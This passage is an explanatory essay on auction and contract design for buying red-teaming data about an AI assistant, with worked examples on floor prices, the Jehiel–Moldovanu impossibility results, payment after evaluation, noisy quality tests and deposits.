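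In this example, the buyer prefers more expensive contributors when each extra dollar of cost brings more than $2 of extra value. A contributor whose cost is $1 higher needs $1 more in payment. A buyer willing to buy at that higher cost must also pay cheaper contributors more, because they could have reported the higher cost. When costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, these two effects together mean that a contributor with cost c counts, on average, as if it cost 2c. In the second row, the buyer's average gain from choosing a contributor with cost c is therefore 3c − 2c = c, so the buyer would prefer the most expensive contributor.

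But a truthful mechanism can't choose the most expensive contributor, because it can never let a contributor sell more by reporting a higher cost. The closest it can get is to ignore the reports and give every contributor the same chance of being chosen.

### A floor price

Often the buyer will worry only about the very cheapest offers. *Data and Code for: Optimal Procurement With Quality Concerns* (Persico, Lopomo and Villa, 2023) describes a mechanism for this, the lowball lottery auction (LoLA). It is a second-price auction with a ceiling, like the one in the previous section, and a floor below which nobody may bid. Contributors whose costs are below the floor all bid the floor, and a lottery among them decides the winner.

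Suppose the buyer of the red-teaming transcripts drops the quality claims and sets a floor of $3,100 and a ceiling of $4,000. A and C, whose costs are $3,000 and $2,500, both bid $3,100, and B bids its true cost of $3,200. A and C each have an even chance of winning, and the winner receives $3,100. On average, the buyer gets 7.5 units for $3,100, or about $413 per unit. An auction without a floor would always buy C's five units for $3,000.

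None of the three can gain by bidding differently. If A bids more than $3,100, it loses to C. If B drops its bid to $3,100, it joins the lottery for a contract on which it would lose $100. Persico and colleagues report that bidders in a LoLA always have a dominant strategy and that, under some conditions, no other incentive-compatible mechanism does better for the buyer, for society, or for any weighted combination of the two.

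They also estimated what the Italian government could have gained by using the optimal mechanism, which turned out to be a LoLA, instead of the first-price auctions it held. In a first-price auction, the winner is paid its own bid. The estimate depends on a model of how the bidders would have behaved under rules they never faced.

*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) includes an example of how much a floor can limit a buyer's ability to choose between sellers. Two sellers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an item that costs c to supply is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer. Value rises quickly with cost at first and then levels off, so the main risk is buying a very cheap item. Under Zhang's formula, the best floor is 0.75, which gives the buyer an average gain of about 0.368, compared with 0.333 for either a plain auction or a random choice.

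This is an improvement of about a tenth, but 56% of the time both sellers have costs below the floor and a lottery picks the winner. The buyer then can't identify the cheaper seller, and it never learns which one is better.

A price floor also makes the buyer overpay people whose data are cheap for reasons other than poor quality. The bookkeeper's report costs little to write and may be worth a great deal, but the buyer would still have to pay at least the floor chosen to keep out bad data.

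### Gaps between the permitted bids

A floor on bids suppresses competition among the cheaper contributors, which is the wrong place to do so if quality rises slowly with cost among them but quickly among the expensive ones. Zhang's bid-restricted auction deals with this by permitting bids only within certain intervals. A contributor whose cost falls in a gap between intervals rounds up to the next permitted bid, and a lottery settles ties.

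Zhang's main example is a machine that earns money for its buyer until it breaks down, with more expensive machines lasting longer. To put it in dollars, suppose two sellers have costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. The cheapest machine is worth about $7,500 to the buyer and the most expensive about $30,300, with most of the increase near the top of the cost range. The best rule permits only bids from $0 to $3,460 or of exactly $10,000.

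If both sellers bid in the lower interval, the usual second-price rule applies. If both bid $10,000, a coin toss picks the winner, who receives $10,000. If only one bids in the lower interval, paying that seller the second-lowest bid of $10,000 would tempt sellers with costs in the gap to bid low as well.

For example, suppose a seller has a cost of $5,000 and its rival has bid $10,000. If the seller also bids $10,000, it wins half the time and gains $2,500 on average. If it bid $3,460 and still received $10,000, it would always win and gain $5,000. Zhang therefore reduces the payment in this case. A seller in the gap with cost c must gain no more by bidding $3,460 than the (10,000 − c)/2 it expects from a tie at $10,000, so the payment can be at most (10,000 + c)/2. This limit is lowest at the bottom of the gap, where c is $3,460 and the limit is $6,730. The payment cannot be below $6,730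 either, or sellers with costs just below $3,460 would prefer to bid $10,000 and win half the time.

Zhang proves that, with this adjustment, a seller's dominant strategy is to bid their true cost if that bid is permitted, and otherwise to round up. The buyer's average gain is about $4,480, compared with $4,130 for a plain second-price auction and $3,940 for a random choice. A floor price would not have helped in this example. The drawback is again in selection, since both sellers fall in the gap about 43% of the time, and the buyer then chooses at random between two machines that may differ in value by thousands of dollars.

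### What these auctions need the buyer to know

Both designs rely on the buyer knowing how quality tends to vary with cost, but Zhang shows that the results still hold if the buyer knows only the average value it would get at each cost. A developer could perhaps estimate this from past purchases if it had kept records of what contributors charged and what their findings turned out to be worth.

Cost and quality may not be strongly related in red teaming. A skilled tester can find more in an afternoon than a beginner does in two weekends, so good data sometimes cost the least to produce. If cost is unrelated to quality, every contributor is worth the same to the buyer on average, and the best choice is an ordinary lowest-cost auction with a price ceiling. The buyer gets average quality at a competitive price, but a contributor that knows its data are excellent has no way to benefit from that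 quality.

Zhang's analysis also takes the set of sellers as given. This matters a lot with a floor price, because everyone who bids the floor has an equal chance of winning. Suppose 98 people with worthless transcripts and almost no costs hear that the buyer pays at least $3,100, and they all bid the floor alongside A and C. A's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in 100, and the buyer gets 0.15 units on average for its $3,100. Without the floor, the same people would drive the price down to almost nothing. The buyer would still receive worthless transcripts, but it would lose little money on them, and people would have little reason to submit them.

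A developer could screen entrants, for instance by asking for credentials or past work, but these auctions were meant to work without such additional evidence of quality.

### Would a weaker guarantee be enough?

The argument so far covers only DSIC mechanisms. Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, under which honesty need only be best on average. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) showed that weakening the requirement in this way generally does not help when private information has several dimensions and affects other people's values.

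In the model, a group chooses among alternatives, such as whose data to buy. Each participant has private information, called signals, and each participant's benefit from an alternative is a weighted sum of signals, possibly including other people's. A choice is efficient if it gives the largest total benefit. The mechanism may pay participants any amounts, and the payments need not balance.

A theorem in the 1999 version by Jehiel and Moldovanu fits the data purchase almost exactly. It concerns a participant whose information matters to somebody else but does not directly affect the participant's own benefit. If the efficient choice depends on this information, no mechanism can both choose efficiently and make honesty the participant's best strategy on average.

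Suppose again that each unit is worth $700. The buyer should then choose A, whose surplus is $4,000 against B's $2,400. If B really had 12 units, its surplus would be $5,200 and the buyer should choose B. An efficient mechanism must therefore be more likely to choose B when B's quality is higher. But B's gain depends only on its cost, its payment and its chance of being chosen. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that under an honest mechanism, a participant's chance of being chosen cannot vary with something that does not affect the participant's gain.

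Giving contributors a stake in quality does not solve this. Suppose a firm runs its business on the developer's assistant and saves $50 for each new finding the developer buys and fixes. If the firm has eight findings and a cost of $3,200, its net cost of selling is $2,800. A similar firm with four findings and a cost of $3,000 has the same net cost, so the two firms will make the same choices even though the first has twice as many findings to offer. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit this kind of example to the economist Eric Maskin.

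Their main theorem covers a harder case, in which a participant has a separate signal for each alternative, and each signal affects how much everyone, including the participant, benefits from that alternative. A mechanism can then be both efficient and truthful only if the relative weight of any two signals is the same for the participant as for the group. If two signals count equally for the participant but in a ratio of two to three for the group, the mechanism fails. The condition holds when signals affect only their owners, or when each signal affects everyone equally, but otherwise it would hold only by coincidence.

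### Does the impossibility apply to this purchase?

The theorem assumes that private information has at least two dimensions that can vary separately. Cost and quality clearly can. If quality followed exactly from cost, there would be only one dimension, and efficient selection would be possible as long as an extra dollar of cost brought less than a dollar of extra value. (The earlier turning point was $2 because the buyer there was maximising its own gain, which includes what it saves on payments.)

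It also assumes that one participant's information affects another's benefit, which is true here because the quality of the transcripts matters mainly to the developer.

The assumption most likely to fail is that participants' signals are statistically independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call their most restrictive assumption. Two firms that test the same assistant will often find the same flaws, and the supplier who received the building firm's money twice knows something about the bookkeeper's report. When signals are correlated, B and its less productive twin expect different reports from the others, so the buyer could in principle tell them apart by making payments depend on those reports. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation makes some efficient mechanisms possible, but they note that the existing ones are unintuitive and may require unlimited payments.

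Correlation does not restore the stronger DSIC guarantee, though. The argument about B and its twin held the other firms' reports fixed, so it did not depend on what B or its twin expected those reports to be.

The theorem rules out only perfectly efficient selection. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that when the difficulty comes entirely from information that does not affect its owner, the best available mechanism can ignore that information. Here, the buyer would ignore the quality claims and treat each contributor as having the average quality for its cost, as in Zhang's auction.

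*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion about mechanisms in which honesty must be best whatever the others' private information is. When signals have several dimensions, the only non-random rules that generally meet this condition make the same choice whatever participants report. This would rule out even a lowest-cost auction if it applied here, but contributors care only about whether they themselves sell. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani) shows that rules whose choices depend on the reports can meet the condition when each participant cares only about what it receives itself.

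Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, identified another implicit assumption in the earlier impossibility results, that nobody observes how much they have benefited before the final payments are made. Mezzetti proved that an efficient mechanism exists if the group first makes its choice, the participants then see their own benefits, and the payments come last. A developer can follow this order by taking delivery of the transcripts and evaluating them before it pays.

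## Does paying after evaluation make quality claims truthful?

In the simplest auction where the buyer pays after evaluating the data, contributors make no quality claims. Each contributor bids a price per unit of quality, and the lowest bidder wins. The winner delivers its data, and the buyer counts the useful units and pays the second-lowest bid for each one. Zhang's auctions could not use such a count, because the buyer in that model cannot verify quality.

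If the three red-teaming firms bid their true costs per unit, A bids $300, B $400 and C $500. A wins, delivers 10 units and receives 10 × $400 = $4,000, just as it did when the buyer knew the quality in advance. B can no longer profit by pretending to have 12 units. It would have to bid as if its $3,200 cost covered 12 units, or about $267 each. That bid beats A's, but the buyer counts only eight units and pays 8 × $300 = $2,400, so B loses $800. The same exaggeration earned B $400 when the buyer paid for claimed units.

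The proof is short. Let c be a contributor's cost, q its true number of units and p the lowest price that anyone else bids. If the contributor wins, it gains

p·q − c = q·(p − c/q).

This is positive when p is above c/q and negative when p is below it. A bid of c/q wins in the first case and loses in the second, so no other bid can do better, whatever the others do, which makes the auction DSIC.

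The earlier impossibility argument no longer applies, because the payment now depends on the buyer's count of usable findings. B breaks even at $400 per unit, while the seller with the same cost but only two usable findings breaks even at $1,600.

### When the count is imperfect

The count does not have to be exact. If the buyer's test sometimes misses a real unit and sometimes credits a false one but is right on average, the winner still expects to gain p·q − c, so a contributor that cares only about its average gain should still bid c/q. It may lose money on a particular sale, though. If the buyer is equally likely to credit A with six units or 14, A receives either $2,400, which is $600 less than its cost, or $5,600.

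This tolerance for noise can save the buyer a lot of work. If A submits 20 conversations, the buyer can test four chosen at random and multiply the number that are usable by five. This estimate is right on average, so A's best bid doesn't change.

A risk-averse contributor also has a dominant strategy, which is to bid the lowest price at which it would accept the gamble. But that price is higher than its cost per unit. If A required at least $420 per unit to accept the risk of the test, B would win at $400 and the buyer would get the data with the higher cost per unit.

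A test that misses the same share of everyone's units does no harm. If the test finds only 80% of each seller's units, A bids $375, B bids $500, and A again receives 500 × 8 = $4,000. But suppose A's conversations are in Portuguese and the graders miss 40% of its units, while they catch all of B's and C's. A has to bid $500, so B wins with a bid of $400, and the buyer pays $500 for each of B's eight units.

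False positives are more dangerous because they help sellers whose data is worthless. If a seller's worthless transcripts cost $20 to make and the test credits them with a tenth of a unit on average, the seller's honest bid is $200 per unit, which beats A. The buyer then pays only about $30 but loses A's 10 findings. Even with a perfect test, a seller whose worthless data cost nothing to make loses nothing by bidding a dollar and winning, which is one argument for requiring a deposit.

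Contributors may also be unsure of their own quality. A firm that has not yet done the work can bid its cost divided by the number of units it expects to deliver, but this is safe only if the other bids carry no information about that number. Suppose A expects 14 units if the assistant's flaws are easy to find and six if they are hard, with equal chances. B has already checked which case holds and knows it will deliver 16 units in the easy case or eight in the hard one, so it bids $200 or $400 per unit. If A bids $300, based on its average of 10 units, it wins only in the hard case. It is then paid B's bid of $400 for each of six units, or $2,400, for work that costs $3,000. A's best bid depends on what B knows, so A has no dominant strategy.

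### Ratios and surpluses

The buyer learns the ratio of cost to quality from the winning bid, but not the quality itself. A bid of $300 could come from A or from a firm with a single finding that cost $300. A fourth firm with one finding that cost it $200 would beat A, and the buyer would get one unit instead of 10.

Ewerhart and Fieseler (2003), in *Procurement Auctions and Unit-Price Contracts*, found that unit-price bidding can select the wrong supplier in ordinary procurement too, but may still benefit the buyer because it subsidises weaker bidders, and the extra competition cuts the winner's profit. Reducing the supplier's profit does little to help a developer that wanted 10 findings and received one.

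If the buyer knows what a unit is worth, it can compare surpluses instead. Each contributor bids its surplus, which is the value of its data to the buyer minus its cost, and the highest bid wins. After counting the winner's units, the buyer pays their value minus the runner-up's surplus. If each unit is again worth $700, A wins with a surplus of $4,000 and receives $7,000 − $2,400 = $4,600, the same as the VCG payment when quality is known.

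The winner's profit is the value of its units minus its cost, minus the runner-up's surplus. The value minus the cost is the winner's own true surplus, so a bidder wants to win exactly when its surplus is larger than its rival's, and honesty is again dominant. If B bids as though it had 12 units, it beats A but receives only $5,600 − $4,000 = $1,600, which is $1,600 less than its cost. The buyer gets both an efficient choice and honest bids, which Jehiel and Moldovanu showed to be impossible when payments depend only on reports.

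This version requires the buyer to announce its true value per unit and exposes the contributor to larger losses. If A delivers only three units, their value of $2,100 is less than the $2,400 the buyer deducts, so A owes the buyer $300 and still bears its own costs.

### Where the idea comes from

The surplus auction is a special case of Mezzetti's mechanism, in which each participant receives the total benefit the others report after the decision has taken effect, minus a charge the participant cannot influence. For A, the benefit is the $7,000 the data turn out to be worth to the buyer, and the charge is B's surplus of $2,400.

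*Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) describes a case close to a data purchase. An owner privately knows an item's quality, q, and a cost, c. The item is worth 2q − c to the owner and q to a possible buyer, so the owner should sell when c is greater than q. No payment based only on the owner's reports can produce this outcome. But if the owner is paid whatever benefit the buyer later reports, the owner gets q from selling and 2q − c from keeping the item, and so prefers to sell exactly when c is greater than q.

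The payments in this example also remove the buyer's reason to lie about what it received. The buyer pays an amount equal to the quality the owner claimed, and the owner receives an amount equal to the quality the buyer reports. If the true quality is 1.5 and the owner claims 1.5, a buyer that reports 1 still pays 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 goes to a third party. If the owner claims 1.9 and the buyer reports truthfully, the buyer pays 1.9 but the owner still receives 1.5. In the simple auction per measured unit, by contrast, the buyer saves $400 for each of A's findings it doesn't count. That auction's guarantee covers only contributors and assumes the buyer is honest.

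Mezzetti's guarantee is weaker than DSIC because it requires the other participants to be honest. If they are, honesty is a best choice whatever their private information. An owner who expects the buyer to under-report has reason to misstate quality and keep the item. The buyer also gains nothing by measuring carefully, since its payment does not depend on the result. Mezzetti notes that the mechanism still works if the buyer's benefit is random, as long as it equals q on average and participants are risk-neutral.

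A developer may never directly observe how much it gained from fixing a flaw. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) addresses this kind of problem by basing payments on data about a common factor that affects everyone's benefit, so participants do not have to see their own final payoffs. For red teaming, one such factor might be how often ordinary users later run into the same flaw.

Deb and Mishra (2014), in *Implementation with Contingent Contracts*, trace the theory of payments that depend on results to a 1985 paper by Hansen and list oil leases, patents and publishing agreements among their uses. They prove that when participants' private information can take only finitely many values, a lump sum plus a fixed share of the result can achieve as much as any more elaborate contract in which a participant's reward rises with the result. A price per unit has this simple form. However, their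 contracts share out the participant's own payoff, while a data buyer sees the value of the data but not the contributor's cost. The theorem therefore only suggests that simple contracts may be enough for buying data.

### Asking for quality as well as cost

A developer may want to know the quantity in advance, for example to hire enough graders. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft (2012), in *Multi-dimensional auctions under information asymmetry for costs and qualities*, designed an auction in which bidders report cost and quality separately and the buyer pays in two steps. They object to earlier designs in which the buyer cancels the auction or imposes a severe fine if quality falls short, because a public agency that did this would face scrutiny for picking an incompetent supplier and would then have to repeat the auction.

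In their auction, the contributor with the highest claimed surplus wins and first receives the claimed value of its data minus the runner-up's surplus. After the buyer observes the true quality, a second payment corrects the first. Added together, the two payments come to

value of measured quality − runner-up's surplus − penalty.

The penalty is the first payment multiplied by ((claimed − true) ÷ true)². Suppose B claims 12 units and reports its true cost. It first receives 8,400 − 4,000 = $4,400. Its claim was 50% too high, so the penalty is 0.5² = 25% of the first payment, or $1,100. Its total payment is therefore 5,600 − 4,000 − 1,100 = $500, so B must return $3,900 and loses $2,700 overall.

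The first two terms are the payment in the surplus auction, which already makes contributors report their surplus honestly. The penalty makes them also report cost and quality honestly. Without it, A could claim two extra units and an extra $1,400 of cost without changing its reported surplus or its payment.

Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft also offer a version that pays a bonus to contributors who deliver more than they promised. Contributors who deliberately promise too little still receive less in total than those who tell the truth, because underpromising lowers the first payment by more than the bonus adds.

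Both proofs assume that the buyer observes quality exactly. If the test is noisy, honest contributors pay penalties too. Suppose A has 10 units and the buyer is equally likely to measure 8 or 12. An honest claim then costs A about $208 in penalties on average. A does best by claiming about 8.9 units, which cuts the average penalty to about $152. A plain surplus auction would not give A this incentive to understate quality, so the penalty gives the buyer information about quality but also distorts it.

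A later paper, *Crowd-sourcing with uncertain quality* (Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft, 2013), considers workers who can only estimate their own quality. Each worker reports an estimate and how precise it is. Part of the winner's payment comes from a scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasters most, on average, when they state what they really believe. In simulations, when workers had made about 50 observations of their own quality, the auction chose the right winner more than 95% of the time. In one run with very imprecise estimates, the wrong worker won and made a loss.

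Workers who lose that auction still bear the cost of their estimates. This would matter in red teaming, where workers mostly learn how many flaws they can find by doing the work.

### A claim that the buyer tests

Hu and colleagues designed their auction for a buyer that must decide how much data to order, which it cannot do well without some idea of quality. The buyer wants to estimate a number, such as the average harmfulness of an assistant's replies, and each sample is one rated reply. In the simplest case, quality is the variance V of a single rating, and a lower variance is better. (More generally, they use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a sample reveals about the number in question.) With n samples, the squared error of the estimate is about V/n. The buyer wants to minimise

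β·V/n + price per sample × n,

where β sets how much the buyer cares about accuracy.

A contributor's score is its price per sample times its claimed variance, which amounts to a price per unit of information. Writing s for the runner-up's score and V for the winner's claimed variance, the rule is:

price per sample = s ÷ V

number of samples = √β × V ÷ √s

Multiplying the two gives a total payment of √(β·s), whatever the winner claimed. The winner forfeits all of it if the buyer's later estimate of the variance is worse than the claim.

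Suppose rating firm D has a cost of $4 per sample and a variance of 16, so its true score is 64. Its rival E has a score of 100, and β is one million. D wins and receives $10,000 in total. The table shows what D gains from three different quality claims if it reports its true cost each time.

| D's claimed variance | Samples D must deliver | D's gain with no test | D's gain with an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
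| 8 | 800 | $6,800 | −$3,200 |
| 16 (true) | 1,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| 20 | 2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

When the test is exact, a seller who overstates quality voids the contract, and one who understates it has to deliver more samples for the same money. Hu and colleagues prove that reporting both cost and quality truthfully is then a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report ever does better, although some may do equally well.

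### Why the test should be lenient

A real buyer can only estimate the variance from the samples it receives, and the estimate will exceed the true value about half the time. If the buyer voids the contract whenever that happens, an honest D receives $10,000 half the time but always bears its cost of $6,400, so it loses $1,400 on average. To break even, an honest winner must pass the test with a probability of at least its own score divided by the runner-up's, which is 64% for D. This minimum rises as the two scores get closer, so the test has to be more reliable.

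Hu and colleagues therefore suggest allowing for estimation error in the contributor's favor. The buyer subtracts a safety margin from the estimated variance to get a lower confidence bound, and voids the contract only if this bound is above the claimed variance. The margin can be set so that honest contributors fail about 5% of the time.

If the ratings follow a normal distribution, D's best claim under this test is a variance of about 16.4, and it gains about $3,380 on average. Under the strict test, its best claim is about 17.3, and it gains about $3,000. So D slightly understates its quality in both cases, but less so under the lenient test.

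The main theorem applies to noisy tests in general. Under it, each contributor has a nearly truthful report that slightly understates quality and slightly overstates cost, and this report is approximately its best choice whatever the others report. Understating quality lowers the risk of failing the test, and overstating cost compensates for the remaining risk. A contributor who submits this report does not expect to lose by taking part. The theorem does not cover contributors at the very top of the permitted range of costs or variances, who cannot report higher values.

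The argument is that a contributor that exaggerates quality by more than the test's margin of error will almost always fail the test and gain nothing. A smaller exaggeration may pass, but it saves the contributor only a little work. Testing more samples reduces the margin of error, and so reduces how much a contributor can gain by lying.

Under sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer, a contributor's remaining advantage from a strategic report is at most of order √(log N / N), where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer could end up ordering. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 cuts this bound by a factor of about seven. Hu and colleagues measure the advantage relative to the size of the contract, which grows in proportion to N, so the bound in dollars rises about 14-fold while the contract grows 100-fold.

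This is weaker than DSIC because truthful reporting is only approximately optimal, but it is stronger than an ordinary Nash equilibrium because it holds whatever the others report.

The buyer also does almost as well as it would if it knew everyone's quality. Hu and colleagues compare its loss, meaning error and payment combined, with the loss it would have if it knew every cost and quality and paid the best contributor exactly its cost. When everyone makes nearly truthful reports, the excess is at most

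√(second-lowest score ÷ lowest score) − 1,

plus a term that shrinks as the test improves. With scores of 64 and 100, the first part is 25%, so the buyer's loss is $20,000 instead of $16,000. This part is the usual price of a second-price auction, and it would remain even if the buyer knew the quality in advance. The calculation assumes that the buyer keeps the data when it voids a contract, which gives a dishonest buyer a reason to fail good data.

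Hu and colleagues tested these incentives in a simulation based on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small images that many people have labelled. The buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human labellers. The ten sellers differ in how many independent labels they provide per image. The buyer cannot find this number by counting labels, because a seller might reuse labels or employ raters who copy one another. The simulation follows one seller that reports its true cost, while the other nine are entirely honest.

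Without a test, this seller's best strategy was to exaggerate as much as possible. Its best claim slightly understated the quality of its data under the lenient test and greatly understated it under the strict test. Both claims moved closer to the truth as the buyer put more weight on accuracy and ordered more data, but they did so considerably faster under the lenient test. The lenient test also made participation worthwhile for many more kinds of seller. The simulation shows only what a calculating seller should do, because no real sellers took part.

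A buyer that could test samples as they arrive might not need the quality claim. It could promise D the same $10,000 and accept samples until it had measured the amount of information it wanted. D would have to deliver about 1,600 samples whatever quality it had claimed.

### How well does red-teaming data fit?

Hu and colleagues' auction would suit a developer that wants to measure how often its assistant gives harmful answers, because the developer could order thousands of rated replies. Red-teamers, however, mostly look for individual flaws, and a batch may contain only a handful.

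A test based on so few findings has little statistical power. Suppose a firm promises that one conversation in five will contain a usable finding. It delivers 40 conversations, and the buyer voids the contract if three or fewer contain one. An honest firm fails about 3% of the time, but a firm whose true rate is one in ten passes about 58% of the time. With 400 conversations, a cut-off that failed about 5% of honest firms would catch the exaggerating firm almost every time. But few outside contributors could deliver 400, and the buyer would have to grade them all. None of the models in this section includes the buyer's cost of evaluation.

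Payment per measured unit works better with small numbers, because the count only has to be right on average. It causes problems when most of the value lies in rare findings. Suppose a specialist's work costs $3,000 and has a 1% chance of uncovering a flaw worth 1,000 units, but otherwise yields nothing. The average is 10 units, the same as A's, so the specialist should also bid $300 per unit. At a price of $400 per unit, the specialist loses $3,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and is owed $400,000 in the other.

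Few individuals would accept that gamble, and many buyers would want to cap the payment. With a $20,000 cap, the specialist would earn $200 on average for $3,000 of work, so they would not take part. The buyer could also learn little from such a specialist's past results, because the specialist has about a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts.

All these auctions also reduce quality to one number. The buyer could count a "medium" finding as one unit and a "high" one as five, but contributors will then work towards that formula. If the buyer counts each successful prompt as a finding, a firm that discovers one weakness can submit 30 paraphrases of it. Because the truthfulness guarantee applies only to what the buyer measures, the firm would be bidding truthfully even though the buyer would be paying 30 times for one weakness.

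Hu and colleagues acknowledge that quality may not fit a formula chosen in advance and that sellers may not know how informative their data are. They suggest asking for a pilot dataset, then testing whether the full delivery resembles it. A pilot of rated replies reveals little of what the seller has to offer, but if the nurse with six usable conversations provides two as a pilot, the developer already has a third of what she was selling.

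### Findings that overlap

Duplicate findings make it harder to buy from several red-teamers at once. Suppose the buyer still values each finding at $700 and can afford two of the three firms. Judged separately, A and B have the largest surpluses, $4,000 and $2,400. But if four of their findings are the same, together they have only 14 distinct findings, worth $9,800, at a cost of $6,200, which leaves a surplus of $3,600. A and C, with no overlap, would have yielded $5,000, and A alone $4,000.

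Paying after evaluation does not correct this choice, because the buyer discovers the overlap only when it has both batches. A and B each know their own findings but not which ones they share. Describing their findings before the auction would give away most of what they are selling.

The buyer must also decide who gets credit for the four shared findings. If it pays both firms in full, it pays for 18 units and gets 14. If it pays each firm only for what the other did not find, it pays for 10. Splitting the credit equally gives A eight units and B six, which adds up to 14, but A's cost per credited unit then depends on who else wins. It is $375 if B wins and $300 if C does.

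Suppose the two lowest bidders win and each receives the third bidder's price of $350. A would gain $500 by winning alongside C but lose $200 by winning alongside B. A has to bid without knowing which will happen, so no bid is best in both cases, and the auction is no longer DSIC as it was with one winner.

Buying one batch at a time would make each count clear, because the buyer would pay only for findings it did not already have. But contributors would then have to decide when to sell. With no overlap, A would win the first auction at B's price of $400 and gain $1,000. If A let B win first, A would win the second auction at C's price of $500 and gain $2,000. But if B's batch contained four of A's findings, A would have only six new findings to sell, at a cost of $500 each, and would gain nothing by waiting.

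## What holds each side to a payment that depends on later evaluation?

When the buyer pays after evaluating the data, each side has to trust the other. The buyer commits to a contributor whose data it has not seen, and the contributor then hands over the data before being paid. The auctions in the previous section rely on the buyer to count honestly, and in most of them the only penalty for bad data is not being paid.

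Refusing to pay deters only contributors who spent money on the work. If the buyer rejects transcripts that cost a contributor $3,000 to produce, that contributor loses $3,000, while someone who spent $20 on worthless transcripts loses only $20.

Suppose the buyer pays a price P for each submission that passes its test. A worthless submission costs c to make and passes with probability p, so its maker gains pP − c on average. If the price is $3,600, the cost is $20 and the chance of passing is 5%, the average gain is $160. Someone who sends in 100 of these submissions spends $2,000 and collects about $18,000.

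The buyer can remove this profit by asking for a deposit D, which it returns only if the submission passes. The average gain is then pP − c − (1 − p)D, which is zero or less when

D ≥ (pP − c) ÷ (1 − p).

In the example, the deposit must be at least 160 ÷ 0.95, or about $168. The person with 100 submissions now forfeits about 95 deposits, worth $16,000, which eliminates the profit.

The required deposit depends heavily on p, which the buyer has to estimate. The deposit has to be $875 if worthless submissions pass 20% of the time, and $3,560 if they pass 50% of the time. People who profit from such submissions will also learn what passes, so a deposit that was large enough at first may become too small.

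### Strict tests keep honest contributors away

A test that catches worthless data will also reject some good data. Suppose an honest firm has a cost of $3,700, the buyer offers a fixed price of $4,000, and the buyer wrongly rejects good data 10% of the time. The firm expects to receive $3,600, so it would lose $100 on average and declines. In an auction, it could raise its bid to $3,700 ÷ 0.9, or about $4,111, to break even, the kind of markup Hu and colleagues predict.

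A deposit increases the loss from a wrongful rejection, but it also lets the buyer use a more lenient test. The table compares three hypothetical tests for this firm, each with the smallest deposit that makes worthless submissions unprofitable.

| Worthless data that pass | Good data that fail | Deposit | Honest firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $975 | $200 |
| 5% | 10% | $189 | −$119 |
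| 1% | 15% | $20 | −$303 |

The firm does best with the largest deposit because it rarely forfeits the money. The buyer loses little by being lenient as long as the deposit deters worthless submissions. But not everyone can put down $975, which is more than the $600 that two weekends of testing cost the nurse.

Contributors who dislike risk will stay away even when they would gain on average. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described how military buyers handled a similar problem by paying a supplier's costs plus a fee when costs were very uncertain. This let them choose firms for their efficiency instead of their ability to bear risk. But he noted that any device for shifting risk can also weaken the incentive to do well.

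Suppose a data buyer pays $1,500 of the price in advance, and contributors keep it whatever the test shows. A person with worthless data keeps it too, so the deposit needed to deter such people rises by exactly $1,500. For an honest contributor, the larger deposit cancels out the advance. Advances therefore help only if the buyer has some other reason to trust the contributor.

Delay is also expensive. If A borrows its $3,000 at 20% a year and the evaluation takes six months, it pays $300 in interest, 30% of the $1,000 profit it expected. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. He waited decades for his reward while officials kept changing the conditions, until King George III intervened.

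### When the buyer cannot take enough away

The buyer may be unable to collect a large enough deposit or recover money it has paid. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) derives the best allocation rule when penalties are capped. Several applicants compete for a prize, such as a grant, and each privately knows how much good it would do with the grant. The funder chooses a winner based on their claims and later learns the truth, but it can take back only a fixed fraction of the prize. That fraction can also represent the chance that a court orders repayment.

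Giving the grant to the applicant with the highest claim does not work. A weak applicant has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it makes the highest possible claim and accepts the risk of a penalty. Stronger applicants then have to exaggerate too. Everyone ends up making the same claim, so the funder is in effect choosing at random.

The funder has to let weak applicants win sometimes to keep them honest. If it can recover 64% of the grant, an applicant who lies and wins still keeps 36%. A weak applicant then does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying only if truthful weak applicants win at least 36% as often as the strongest applicant does.

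With enough applicants, the best rule is for the funder to ask each one only whether its quality is above a threshold. The funder shortlists those who say yes, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner by lottery. Suppose each applicant would deliver between 0 and 10 units of quality, with every amount equally likely. The threshold is then 6.25 units, and the funder also gets 6.25 units on average, compared with 5 from a purely random choice. A funder that could see quality in advance would average 7.5 units from three applicants and 9.9 from 100. With the capped penalty, a funder that can't see it averages 6.25 units in both cases.

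This model has no competing prices, so it is closer to a fixed grant for red teaming than to an auction. Honesty is also only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, keep the stronger dominant-strategy guarantee and ask how many claims somebody has to check. Their main example is a home exam in which students report their own scores, but the arithmetic carries over to contributors who receive whatever they say their data are worth. Suppose a contributor claims $4,000. If the buyer checks and finds a lie, it pays nothing and keeps a deposit D. When the buyer checks a share q of such claims, a contributor with worthless data gains

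(1 − q) × 4,000 − q × D.

If a false claim earns the seller $4,000 when unchecked and forfeits a deposit of D dollars when checked, the seller's expected gain from it is zero when the buyer checks a fraction q = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + D) of claims. Without a deposit, the buyer has to check every claim. A $4,000 deposit cuts that to half, and a $12,000 deposit cuts it to a quarter.

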